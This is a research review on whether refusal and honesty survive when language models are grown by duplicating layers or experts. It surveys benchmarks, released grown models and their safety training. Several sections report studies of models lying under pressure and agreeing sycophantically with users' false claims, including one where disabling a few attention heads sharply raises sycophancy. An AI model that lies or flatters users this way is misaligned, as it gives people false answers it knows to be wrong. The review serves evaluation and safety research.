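These experiments bear on some of the five predictions drawn from duplicated genes, but none tests them fully.

1. Refusal should last only where later training penalizes its loss. Ordinary instruction data often weakened refusal in ungrown models, and safe examples reduced the damage, as the prediction implies. But most of the models that trained on maths or medical questions kept their refusals without any such penalty, so "only" is too strong for short training runs. Nobody has grown a model and then trained it with refusals on one topic but not on another.

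2. Copies may divide refusal topics between them. In UpSafe°C, the copies handle harmful requests and the original handles harmless ones, but the team imposed that division through training. Whether copies would divide weapons and fraud without being told to is untested.

3. A copy may learn a skill that refusal doesn't cover. The new experts in BAR learned maths, code and tool use, but Morrison and colleagues didn't report separate results for harmful requests that depend on those skills. The prediction remains untested.

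4. Uneven copying should change refusal through dosage. UpSafe°C provides indirect support, because it lets an operator raise the safety experts' share of the output without changing any expert's weights. Raising it made the models safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. A direct test would copy some experts more often than others and measure the refusal gap before further training.

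5. Copies should become worse backups for each other as they specialize. When Morrison and colleagues ran only one of BAR's five experts per token, the safety score fell from 94.0 to 86.5, while maths fell from 56.2 to 12.2. Several experts may be able to support refusal, or the router may simply choose the safety expert when it matters. Nobody has tested the prediction by disabling copies in a grown model.

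A 2026 proposal on Manifund, a research funding website, concerns a related question about the order of training. The researchers plan to interrupt the pre-training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its 100 billion tokens, train it to hold a particular value, and then resume pre-training. If the results are promising, they will repeat the experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model with 500 billion tokens. The project would cost about $773,000, mostly for computing.

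The plan doesn't include growing the models, and every model gets further alignment training before the final tests. The results could therefore show whether early alignment leaves a lasting benefit, but not whether it survives continued pre-training without more alignment training. Testing the models just before the final alignment training would show whether it does. Enlarging some of them when pre-training resumes would also fill the left-hand column of the two-by-two comparison, though for the trained value instead of refusal.

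## Does honesty follow the same course as refusal?

Nobody seems to have published a test of honesty, sycophancy or calibration on the same model before and after copying. A function-preserving expansion can't change any of them. For other kinds of growth, and for the training that follows, the evidence is mostly scores on the TruthfulQA benchmark and studies of models that weren't grown. These suggest that a grown model will probably still recognize falsehoods, but they don't show whether it will point them out.

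### Knowing, saying and admitting ignorance

A model that gives a false answer may believe it, may be saying something it doesn't believe, or may be guessing. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) separates the first two by comparing the model's belief B with the truth T and with its statement S. The model is inaccurate if B ≠ T. It lies if S ≠ B and the statement is meant to make someone believe S. A "belief" here is the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie, so the definition doesn't depend on whether models believe things the way people do.

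Sycophancy, which means agreeing with users to please them, is dishonest in this sense when the model's answer contradicts information it has learned. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) also counts guessing, which is a separate problem, as a failure of honesty.

A grown model could become more accurate and less honest at the same time. In a hypothetical example, a tester asks 100 factual questions neutrally, then asks them again while insisting on a wrong answer to each.

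| | Before growth | After growth |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer and states it under pressure | 48 | 52 |
| Knows the answer but agrees with the user | 12 | 28 |
| Doesn't know and admits it | 20 | 5 |
| Doesn't know and guesses wrongly | 20 | 15 |

The model can now answer 80 questions correctly, up from 60. It also gives more correct answers under pressure and makes fewer wrong guesses, so most tests would show an improvement. But under pressure it now gives the correct answer to only 65% of the questions it can answer, down from 80%. When it can't answer a question, it says so 25% of the time, down from 50%.

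### What the usual tests measure

*TruthfulQA* (2021) tests models on questions that people often answer wrongly, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. Human writing contains many of these wrong answers, so a model trained to predict text can learn to repeat them. In the original tests, larger models often did worse. Ren and colleagues note that this trend has since reversed with even larger models.

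The benchmark therefore measures a mix of knowledge and resistance to common errors. It doesn't measure what the model believes, so a wrong answer could be a lie or a mistake. Most growth papers use a multiple-choice version, which measures how much probability the model gives to prewritten true answers rather than false ones.

TruthfulQA scores can also change a great deal without any change to the model's weights. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) raised LLaMA-7B's share of true answers from 31.6% to 54.5% by shifting the activations of selected attention heads during generation, so the model evidently contained information that it wasn't using.

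MASK, the benchmark from Ren and colleagues, comes closer to measuring honesty. It asks the model each question neutrally three times to establish its belief, and adds two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. It then gives the model a reason to lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the kinds of pressure, which include asking the model to invent statistics or continue a draft that contains falsehoods. Another model extracts the belief and the statement so that a program can compare them. The results matched human labels 86.4% of the time.

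Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores on MASK (−0.60). The models came from several developers and differed in their post-training, so this isn't evidence about growth. The scoring may also exaggerate the decline. MASK counts an answer as a lie only when the model has a consistent belief, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often, so more of their answers can be counted as lies.

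Suppose a model has beliefs on 50 of 100 questions and contradicts 20 of those beliefs, and after growth it has beliefs on 80 and contradicts 28. Its honesty score, calculated over all 100 questions, falls from 0.80 to 0.72, even though it now contradicts 35% of its beliefs instead of 40%. A tester comparing a grown model with its original should therefore leave out questions on which either has no consistent belief. The tester should also count evasive answers separately, because a model can avoid lying by evading every question.

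To test sycophancy, *Phare* (2025) presents the same false claim with increasing confidence, from "I heard somewhere that" to "It's an absolute fact". A tester should also include true claims, because otherwise a model that contradicts everyone would look perfectly honest. Refusal tests need harmless prompts for the same reason.

A model can guess only on questions it can't answer, so the useful figure is wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers and admissions of ignorance. In the invented example, this rises from 50% (20/40) to 75% (15/20), even though wrong answers fall from 20 to 15.

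### What grown models score

*SOLAR 10.7B* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) deepened Mistral 7B with copied layers and trained it further. The model's TruthfulQA score rose from 42.2 to 45.0, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 64.2 to 65.5. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the sampling error on a single score is around 3 points, about as large as the gain. The study also had no comparison model that received the same extra training without the added layers, so the improvement could have come entirely from that training.

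Post-training had a much larger effect. Training an instruction-tuned version of SOLAR on pairs of better and worse answers raised its TruthfulQA score from 57.9 to 72.0, but raised its MMLU score by less than a point and didn't change the model's size. A grown assistant's TruthfulQA score may therefore depend far more on its post-training than on its growth.

*LLaMA Pro* (2024) offers a better comparison. One of its experiments trained several versions of LLaMA2-7B on the same legal text. Some had new layers, which started as copies of existing ones with zeroed outputs, and one had an extra expert in each layer. Two kept the original size, and one of these used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights.

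| Version | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before legal training | 38.8 | 46.9 |
| Grown, 8 new layers | 39.8 | 41.7 |
| Grown, 32 new layers | 41.7 | 40.7 |
| Grown, extra experts | 40.1 | 42.5 |
| Not grown, all weights trained | 41.5 | 41.1 |
| Not grown, LoRA | 41.0 | 44.3 |

Growing LLaMA2-7B made no clear difference to its TruthfulQA score. With 1 to 32 new layers spread through the model, the scores ranged from 37.8 to 41.7, and both ungrown versions scored near the top of that range. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the grown versions kept their original weights frozen. LLaMA2-7B is also a base model, so there was no honesty training for growth to undo.

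All the versions in the table lost knowledge, as measured by MMLU, but their TruthfulQA scores rose slightly. When the team grew Mistral-7B and trained it on code and maths, TruthfulQA also rose, from 42.6 to 48.3, while MMLU fell from 62.7 to 60.6. Perhaps the new training weakened popular misconceptions along with facts. A higher TruthfulQA score doesn't always mean that a model knows more, and it doesn't show that the model has become more honest either.

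*DivMoE* (2026) compares grown models with a dense model at larger scale. The team made specialist copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, split them into experts, and trained the resulting mixture. The mixture scored 50.0 on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, compared with 48.8 for a dense model trained on the same amount of text. Plain sparse upcycling, with slightly less training, scored only 43.5, so growth doesn't always improve recall.

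None of the 15 benchmarks in *DivMoE* is a dedicated honesty test. The closest is SQuAD2, which asks questions about a passage, about half of them unanswerable from it. DivMoE scored 33.5, the dense twin 32.7 and plain sparse upcycling 27.0. Each score combines answerable and unanswerable questions, so a model could get 33.5 by answering 67% of the answerable ones correctly and never responding that the others had no answer, or by getting about a third of each kind right. Separate scores would show whether growth had changed how often the model guesses at unanswerable questions.

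Some developers test a model immediately after copying. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that a model with duplicated layers performed comparably to the original on five benchmarks before any further training. Running MASK at the same point would add little work, provided the model can already follow instructions.

### Mixtures of experts and dense models

*MoE-RBench* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows how factual recall and truthfulness can diverge. It fine-tuned mixtures of experts and dense models on the same everyday instructions, then tested recall with Natural Questions and truthfulness with TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA tests were run with and without DoLa, which chooses tokens by contrasting the predictions of later and earlier layers.

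| Model | Type | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA with DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Dense | 1.8 | 38.9 | 57.8 |
| MoLM-350M, K = 2 | Mixture | 3.7 | 37.1 | 59.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Dense | 3.0 | 38.1 | 59.5 |
| MoLM-700M, K = 4 | Mixture | 5.5 | 37.8 | 60.8 |
| MoLM-700M, K = 2 | Mixture | 7.0 | 35.0 | 58.3 |
| OpenLlama-3B | Dense | 16.1 | 35.6 | 59.5 |
| LlamaMoE-3B, K = 2 | Mixture | 17.1 | 38.4 | 60.5 |
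| LlamaMoE-3.5B, K = 2 | Mixture | 19.3 | 34.2 | 60.2 |
| LlamaMoE-3.5B, K = 4 | Mixture | 19.9 | 37.4 | 61.0 |

Every mixture recalled more facts than its dense counterpart, but four of the six scored lower on TruthfulQA. Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a mixture's extra parameters may also help it form false beliefs. With DoLa, which doesn't change the weights, five of the six mixtures scored higher than their dense counterparts. This suggests that the models already had much of the information they needed.

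None of these mixtures was grown by copying. The MoLM models were trained from scratch. LlamaMoE's developers split LLaMA-2-7B's feed-forward blocks into experts, and the study compared the result with OpenLlama-3B, not with LLaMA-2-7B. The table therefore can't show how growth affects recall or truthfulness, but it is a reason to measure the two separately in grown models.

### Why accuracy and honesty might separate

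Continued pre-training may improve a grown model's knowledge while its honesty declines. Training on text about history or chemistry teaches a model to recall facts, but seldom to contradict a confident user or admit ignorance. If 99 in 100 factual questions in the training text are followed by an answer and one by "I don't know", a model that can't predict from the question which will follow minimizes its loss by giving "I don't know" a probability of 1%, whether or not it can answer correctly.

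Calibration might last longer. A model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Suppose the text continues with one answer a fraction p of the time, and the model gives that answer probability q. The expected loss is

−p·ln q − (1 − p)·ln(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = p. If p is 0.6, the loss is 0.67 at q = 0.6 and 0.98 at q = 0.9, so pre-training penalizes overconfidence. It does this only for predictions about text, though. If 60% of writers repeat a myth, the model learns to give the myth 60%. A grown model might thus keep fairly sensible probabilities while losing the habit of telling users that it is unsure. This is a derivation from the training objective, and it hasn't been tested on grown models.

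The opposing argument is that honesty draws on so much of a model that disturbing a few parts shouldn't make the model less honest. *HalluTracer* (2026) used a model's internal state before it answered to predict whether the answer would be truthful. In all 18 combinations of model and dataset, averaging the signal over every layer worked better than using the best single layer. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) also found a signal of truthfulness, which carried over to new tasks and tended to be clearer in more advanced models.

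These results show that information about truth is widespread in a model, but they don't show that the tendency to tell the truth is widespread too. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found that the two can change separately. In 12 models, many of the attention heads most active when a user stated a falsehood were also among the most active when the model assessed a false statement by itself. Switching off 13 of these heads in Gemma-2-2B, which has 208, raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

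In a small model, resistance to a user's false claims can depend on a few attention heads. In models with 70 billion parameters, switching off the shared heads no longer had a clear effect, probably because other heads could do the same work. Expert upcycling can change the inputs to attention heads but doesn't copy them. Layer duplication copies the heads and might strengthen the signal that a claim is wrong, which could make the model less sycophantic or make it dispute true claims too.

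Pandey also compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights but newer post-training. Sycophantic agreement fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51, so the internal signal was fairly stable. This resembles the evidence on refusal, where fine-tuned models often still detect harm but stop declining harmful requests. By analogy, a grown model would probably keep its internal signal for what is false, and its honesty would depend on whether later training rewards acting on that signal.

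A first test could be run without growing a model. Duplicating every expert in a top-8 softmax model with K fixed is equivalent, before further training, to halving K in the original. Running MASK on the original with eight experts and then with four would therefore show how that kind of copying affects honesty.

To test the effect of further training, the tester should compare the grown model with its ungrown twin only on questions where both hold the same correct belief, to avoid mistaking a gain in knowledge for a gain in honesty. If one lied on 30% of those questions and the other on 36%, the tester would need about 960 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MASK has 1,000 public examples, and the two models wouldn't share a correct belief on all of them, so a test using it could reliably detect only somewhat larger differences.

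## What do released models that were grown by copying show?

Released models provide little evidence on whether safety training survives growth, because most developers grow a model before that training begins. Of the five grown models below, four started from a base model or from one still in pre-training, and the starting point of the fifth is unclear. Only one of the five has published safety scores.

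### How developers grew them

The oldest of these models is SOLAR 10.7B, released in 2023 by the Korean company Upstage. Kim, Park and colleagues took two copies of Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, and removed the last eight layers from one copy and the first eight from the other. They then joined the copies, so the new model runs layers 1–24 followed by layers 9–32. It has 48 layers, and the middle 16 layers of the original appear twice. At the join, layer 9 receives the output of layer 24, which is a smaller jump than in plain stacking.

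Performance still dropped after copying but recovered quickly during continued pre-training. Upstage then trained the model on instructions and on pairs of better and worse answers. Most of this data covered general tasks and maths, and the paper describes no separate safety stage.

ServiceNow, an American software company, deepened Pixtral-12B-Base from 40 layers to 48. *Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker* (2025) calls this depth upscaling, the SOLAR team's term for copying layers, but doesn't explain how ServiceNow filled the eight new layers. The company continued pre-training the model on text and images, then fine-tuned it on millions of example answers. Some covered security and content moderation, but the team says it put performance first and didn't pursue safety as deeply.

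The next version, ServiceNow's *Apriel-1.6-15b-Thinker*, also has 15 billion parameters. According to its model card, it had more continued pre-training, fine-tuning on 2.4 million examples, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The card gives results for more than 30 benchmarks, none of them about safety, and advises anyone deploying the model to add their own filters.

LongCat-Flash, from the Chinese company Meituan, is much larger, with 560 billion parameters. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) confirms that the model began with stacking. Meituan trained a 14-layer model from random weights on tens of billions of tokens, then placed a second copy of all 14 layers on top. The first stage of pre-training used about 20 trillion tokens, and the small model's training used less than 0.5% as many. Meituan's experiments suggested that training the small model for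 too long before stacking could make the large one learn less efficiently.

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Marco-MoE*, describe two mixtures of experts that Alibaba made from Qwen3-0.6B-Base. For the larger one, they cut each feed-forward block into four slices and made 64 versions of each slice, for 256 experts in total. They replaced some of each version's weights with random numbers and started the router from zero. After training on 5.1 trillion tokens, the model learned from example answers and then from two stronger Qwen assistants, which gave feedback on every token it wrote. If the finished model refuses harmful requests, it may have learned this from those assistants.

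The unclear case is Shanghai AI Laboratory's trillion-parameter model. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) says that the laboratory expanded an earlier model, Intern-S1, to four times as many experts, continued pre-training on 6 trillion tokens, and then used reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't specify whether the expansion started from a base version of Intern-S1 or a finished assistant.

| Grown model | Source model | What was copied | Training after growth | Safety training before growth | Safety training after growth | Published safety results |
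|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR 10.7B | Mistral 7B (base) | Layers 9–24 | Continued pre-training, instruction and preference training | Not reported | Not reported as a separate stage | Not reported |
| Apriel-1.5 | Pixtral-12B-Base | Eight layers added; method not reported | Continued pre-training, fine-tuning | Not reported | Some, during fine-tuning | Not reported |
| Apriel-1.6 | Apriel-1.5 | No further growth reported | Continued pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | As for Apriel-1.5 | Not reported as a separate stage | Not reported |
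| LongCat-Flash | Meituan's own 14-layer model | All 14 layers | Over 20 trillion tokens, then post-training | None | Yes, covering more than 40 categories | Four private tests |
| Marco-MoE | Qwen3-0.6B-Base | Slices of feed-forward blocks | 5.1 trillion tokens, fine-tuning, learning from stronger models | Not reported | Not reported as a separate stage | Not reported |
| Intern-S1-Pro | Intern-S1 (version not reported) | Experts | 6 trillion tokens, reinforcement learning | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

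### Do developers grow first and add safety later?

The first half of this expectation mostly holds. InfiX-V1 also fits, since it went through four expansions before post-training. Expanding first makes practical sense because a grown model needs a lot of further pre-training, and a developer who had already turned the model into an assistant would probably have to repeat much of the post-training.

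Meituan is the only one of these developers to describe its safety training in detail. It sorted requests into more than 40 categories and assigned each category one of five responses, ranging from full compliance to a firm refusal. People checked both the categories and the example answers. Meituan also trained LongCat-Flash to recognize when a long document lacks the information needed to answer a question. This skill is closer to honesty than to refusal, but Meituan published no separate score for it.

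On Meituan's private safety tests, LongCat-Flash scored 84.0 for harmful content and 91.2 for criminal activity, the highest of the six models with results. It came second on misinformation, with 81.7, and last on privacy, with 94.0. The privacy result is probably not a serious weakness, because all the privacy scores are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, of which LongCat-Flash would have failed five and DeepSeek-V3.1 one.

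These scores are evidence that a model grown by stacking can end up about as safe as its competitors. However, Meituan didn't report how often the models refused harmless requests, so the refusal gap is unknown. The scores also can't show that safety training survives growth, because the 14-layer model had no safety training.

Intern-S1-Pro could be more informative if its source was a finished assistant. Its router divides the experts into eight groups and selects one from each. The laboratory arranged the copies so that the eight selected experts would be copies of the one or two that the original model would have ranked highest. If the copies keep their original router scores, the newly expanded model behaves roughly like the original running one or two experts per token instead of eight. Potraghloo and colleagues found that some models became much more likely to give harmful answers after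 far smaller reductions in the number of experts used per token.

A test on a model with about 30 billion parameters supported the laboratory's choice. The arrangement slightly outperformed the unexpanded model after 2,000 training steps. Spreading the original's top eight experts across the groups instead lowered performance by more than 20 points. The best arrangement for capability could therefore be risky for refusal, although nobody has published a test of this.

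### What a comparison with the source model can show

*Intern-S1-Pro* reports that the expanded model scored 93.1 on a maths competition, up from 86.0 for Intern-S1, and 86.6 on a broad knowledge test, up from 83.5. The lab had also added trillions of training tokens and changed the post-training, so we can't credit the gains to growth alone.

The same problem would affect a comparison of refusal. Ignoring interactions, the change in the refusal gap is

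total change = effect of growth + effect of further pre-training + effect of new post-training.

Suppose the source model has a gap of 0.80 and the finished grown model has a gap of 0.85. Growth might have lowered the gap by 0.20 and further pre-training by another 0.10, before new post-training raised it by 0.35. Or growth might have had no effect, while further pre-training lowered the gap by 0.05 and post-training raised it by 0.10. The final gap is the same in both cases, but growth did serious damage only in the first.

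The comparison is still useful to someone choosing between the two models, who needs to know which one refuses better but not why. A large fall in the gap would be a good reason to investigate the new training recipe. But a stable or rising gap wouldn't show that the original safety training had survived.

On ServiceNow's average of text benchmarks, Apriel-1.6 scored 53.6 and Apriel-1.5 scored 46.6, although the models are the same size and no growth was reported between them. A similar difference between a grown model and its source could therefore come entirely from training. Testing both Apriel models for refusal would show the combined effect of the later training on refusal, with size held constant.

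To separate the three effects in a new model, a developer would need to compare it with a model trained the same way but not grown, and to test refusal both just after copying and just before the new post-training. A smaller model from the same family can't serve as the comparison, because its developer may have trained it differently.

### When growth comes after safety training

Developers usually copy a model's parts before chat training, but someone who enlarges a public chat model copies them afterwards. Sun, Yu and colleagues did this in UpSafe°C, but they trained the copies on safety data. A developer interested only in capability might leave that data out.

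Suppose this developer used SOLAR's method on a 32-layer chat model. The grown model would keep every original layer but run layers 9–24 twice. In Llama-3-8B, which also has 32 layers, those include the two layers where Joad and colleagues found the strongest refusal directions. Continued pre-training might restore the benchmark scores as quickly as it did for SOLAR but fail to restore refusal.

Community self-merges, which join copies of a model's own layers, carry a different risk because their makers often release them without further training. If the source is a chat model, users get whatever refusal remains immediately after copying. Kim, Park and colleagues mention a community model, Mistral-11B-v0.1, whose maker independently joined layers in the same way as SOLAR. Ng's repeated-layer models are among the few well-documented examples.

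Even one more pass through the same layers may change how safely a looped model responds. Wang, Qi and colleagues found that, after ordinary safety fine-tuning, Ouro-1.4B gave harmful answers to 6.9% of plain harmful requests with three passes and 31.9% with four. For Ouro-2.6B, the figures were 31.6% and 68.8%. In the earlier test, by contrast, Ouro's answers became less harmful with more loops, so whether extra passes help or hurt may depend on how the model was fine-tuned. The rates with three passes may also be lower partly because the models refused too readily, turning down harmless requests as well. A self-merge has not been trained to run its layers repeatedly, so its behaviour is even harder to predict.

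Safety training could also come before growth if developers grow a model repeatedly. Within a single pre-training run, they have some reason to grow it only once. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) compared two ways of building a 24-layer model with 1.1 billion parameters. Growing it in one step gave an average accuracy 2.4 points higher than starting with six layers and doubling twice. But a company that releases a new model every few months might grow each finished assistant into the next one to avoid paying for the same training again.

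If each round preserved 90% of the refusal gap and nobody repeated the safety training, four rounds would leave 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the original gap. The 90% is invented, but losses too small to notice in one round could add up this way. Repeating safety training after every round could prevent this, as long as the developer also tested the model each time.

Loss curves wouldn't reliably show whether a grown model had kept its refusals. *EMO* describes repeatedly adding experts during pre-training, with random weights instead of copied ones. Different ways of setting those weights led to similar final losses, although some caused a larger temporary spike. Such a spike matters little if safety training comes at the end, but a model that was already safety-trained might not regain its refusals when the loss recovers.

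Safety data in pre-training makes the order harder to determine, because a base model may already have learned to refuse some requests. Marco-MoE's pre-training included general instructions with answers, some translated. Jiang and colleagues give shares for this set that add up to roughly 310 billion tokens over the whole run, but they don't say how many of the answers are refusals. If one token in 10,000 came from a refusal, the model would have trained on about 31 million tokens of refusals before post-training began.

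Marco-MoE was trained on that data after growth, so the data could only have helped the grown model learn to refuse. But anyone who enlarged Marco-MoE's base version again would be starting with a model that might already have a weak tendency to refuse. Before assuming that a base model has no safety training to lose, a developer should give it harmful and harmless requests in a chat format and measure its refusal gap.
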